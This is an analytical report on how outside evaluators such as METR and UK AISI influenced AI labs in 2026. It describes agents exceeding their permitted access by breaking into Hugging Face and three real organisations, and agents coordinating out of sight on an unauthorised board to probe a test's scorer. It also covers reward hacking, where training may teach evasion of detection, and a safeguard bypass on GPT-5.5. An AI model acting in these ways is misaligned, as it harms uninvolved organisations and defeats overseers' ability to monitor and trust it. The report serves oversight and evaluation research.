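In April 2026 UK AISI tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model with strong hacking abilities that OpenAI planned to offer to the general public. AISI's experts found a serious weakness in about six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers in its own programme had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious bypass OpenAI had verified.

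Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not verify the final version. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 anyway. The repair may well have worked, and OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious users. But the public had only OpenAI's account of the repair and of the tests that confirmed it.

The institute's finding probably influenced OpenAI, which had to respond to a specific fault that government experts had demonstrated. It is less clear whether the finding affected the release. If OpenAI had waited for the institute to retest the model before releasing it, that would have been evidence that the finding changed the release decision as well as led to a repaired safeguard.

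### The Hugging Face investigation

After something goes wrong, outside evaluators can also establish what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR and Redwood Research investigated and published their findings on 26 August. METR lists the work as a partnership with OpenAI, which controlled the researchers' access and could redact their report.

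The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

These details affect what a company decides to fix. If it believed the agents were trying to get the answers, it might only store them more securely. If the agents were coordinating to probe the scoring system, it also needs to detect communication between them and stop them from interfering with the scorer.

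The incident had consequences outside OpenAI. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony about it to the US Senate on 30 September. Ball (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei named the incident as one of two developments that had persuaded him the industry should slow down. He might have reached the same view without METR and Redwood, since OpenAI published its own report too, but their involvement gave legislators and rival labs an account that OpenAI had not written alone.

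The investigation is weaker evidence that anything changed inside OpenAI. The researchers were there to explain the agents' behaviour, and identifying the cause of one incident doesn't show that the company has prevented another.

### Release decisions and routines

METR's risk-report reviews came too late to change the original release decisions. The May review covered a model that had been public for months, and the November review covered the models Anthropic had in July. METR also tests some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and those tests are more likely to affect a launch.

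The most prominent delay of the autumn affected training rather than a release. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

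This delay can't be credited to METR's November findings, because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October. Tech Trenches also notes that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm when training begins. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

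Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models. Work on safety and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify. METR's staff inside the company would be well placed to check whether Anthropic follows this rule, if their remit covers it.

There is better evidence that outside review has become more routine. METR reviewed one Anthropic risk report in 2025 and has published four more reviews since. In early 2026, it spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several. That summer, it did similar work at OpenAI with Redwood.

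The terms of METR's reviews of Anthropic also changed between May and November. In May, Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but did neither. It let METR say publicly that a review was in progress, so people would have noticed if nothing had been published. METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future, and by November it had those terms, along with the right to tell readers when Anthropic had redacted something. But Anthropic also redacted far more in November, when it had shown METR much more sensitive data.

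Outside review of these reports still depends largely on management inviting it. The trust that elects most of Anthropic's board can request an external review, but *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report.

### When testing causes harm

Testing a model's hacking ability can endanger people who have nothing to do with the test. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April. One model, Claude Mythos 5, created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

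In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations. The halt was a reasonable way to protect other organisations while the company made testing safer. But it also reduced independent scrutiny of the models' hacking ability just after it became clear how much damage they could do. A better long-term solution would be to check that the test environment is properly isolated before the model starts work.

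Evaluators can be a security risk because they hold information that criminals or rival labs might want. METR reported two incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-like access to several labs would be a more attractive target.

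A lab can also make a test less informative by training its model on the faults the test revealed. METR raised a version of this problem in the 2025 pilot. Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against "reward hacks", cases where the model earned a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Training against the hacks Anthropic detected might have taught the model to stop reward hacking, or only to avoid detection.

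Anthropic's main evidence that the model had really improved was that hacks in its code and mentions of hacking in its reasoning had fallen at the same rate. The company argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its behaviour. METR replied that it wasn't obvious which should fall faster. It is also hard to tell whether a model has really improved when a lab trains on an evaluator's results, because a better score the second time may only reflect practice on the test.

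Finally, a favourable report can make people overlook whatever the evaluator didn't examine. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed 11-month gap in a classifier that detects dangerous requests related to chemical and biological weapons. METR had not reviewed the sections on those weapons in the February report, so its agreement that the risk from automated research was very low gave no assurance about such classifiers. A reader who remembered only that METR had agreed with Anthropic could easily have missed this limit.

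### Would the labs have changed anyway?

Evaluators had a clearer influence on some of these changes than on others:

| Change | What the lab did | Outside confirmation | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim about training pressure, 2025 | Investigated again and revised its report | METR read the revision | Little, since Anthropic had first given a different answer |
| Claim about the staff survey, May 2026 | Expected to correct the wording | Indirect, as METR issued no further review | An internal reviewer might have noticed the error |
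| Claim about acceleration, November 2026 | Declared the threshold met | METR examined past progress, but the public can't check the forecasts | Anthropic's own data and its duties to investors |
| GPT-5.5 safeguard, April 2026 | Reported a repair | UK AISI could not verify the final version | OpenAI's own testing might have found the fault |
| Start of training, autumn 2026 | Reported a delay until January | None | Anthropic's concern about theft and alignment |
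| Terms for METR's reviews, 2026 | Replaced a general veto with redaction rights | METR published the new terms | Public pressure for independent evaluation |

Evaluators have most clearly changed what labs write. That can be valuable because regulators and investors rely on labs' documents, but correcting a sentence is much easier for a lab than postponing a product. Labs could therefore accept many corrections while resisting the changes they would find hardest to make. Some corrections made a lab's account of its own models less reassuring, so it would be too harsh to call the corrections symbolic compliance.

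The labs in these cases also agreed to the scrutiny, and a lab that invites METR to review its work is probably more willing than most to admit mistakes. Its response may be a poor guide to how a reluctant lab would behave. Nobody has run a randomised experiment on AI labs like the one on factories in Gujarat, so there is no comparison group.

Comparing drafts can also understate an evaluator's influence, because staff who know that METR will read a report may check their claims more carefully before METR sees it, and those changes wouldn't appear in a list of corrections. The comparison can overstate METR's influence too. Anthropic's internal reviewers examined the 2025 report at the same time as METR, so they may have prompted some of the improvements between drafts.

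Findings that labs ignored would be good evidence against the value of evaluation, but they are hard to find. The closest example is the May review. METR told Anthropic that its case was inadequate and expected two changes in response, which left seven of METR's nine objections in place. Anthropic didn't ignore METR, but METR agreed that the risk was very low, so the company had little reason to rebuild the argument for that model. The GPT-5.5 case is also ambiguous, because OpenAI acted on the finding but released the model before the institute could confirm the fix.

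A stronger counterexample would be a lab that received a serious warning, changed nothing and released the model. The public might never hear of such a case, because the lab would have good reason to block the evaluator's findings and some labs have had the power to do so. Until recently Anthropic could veto METR's reviews, and OpenAI had the legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol.
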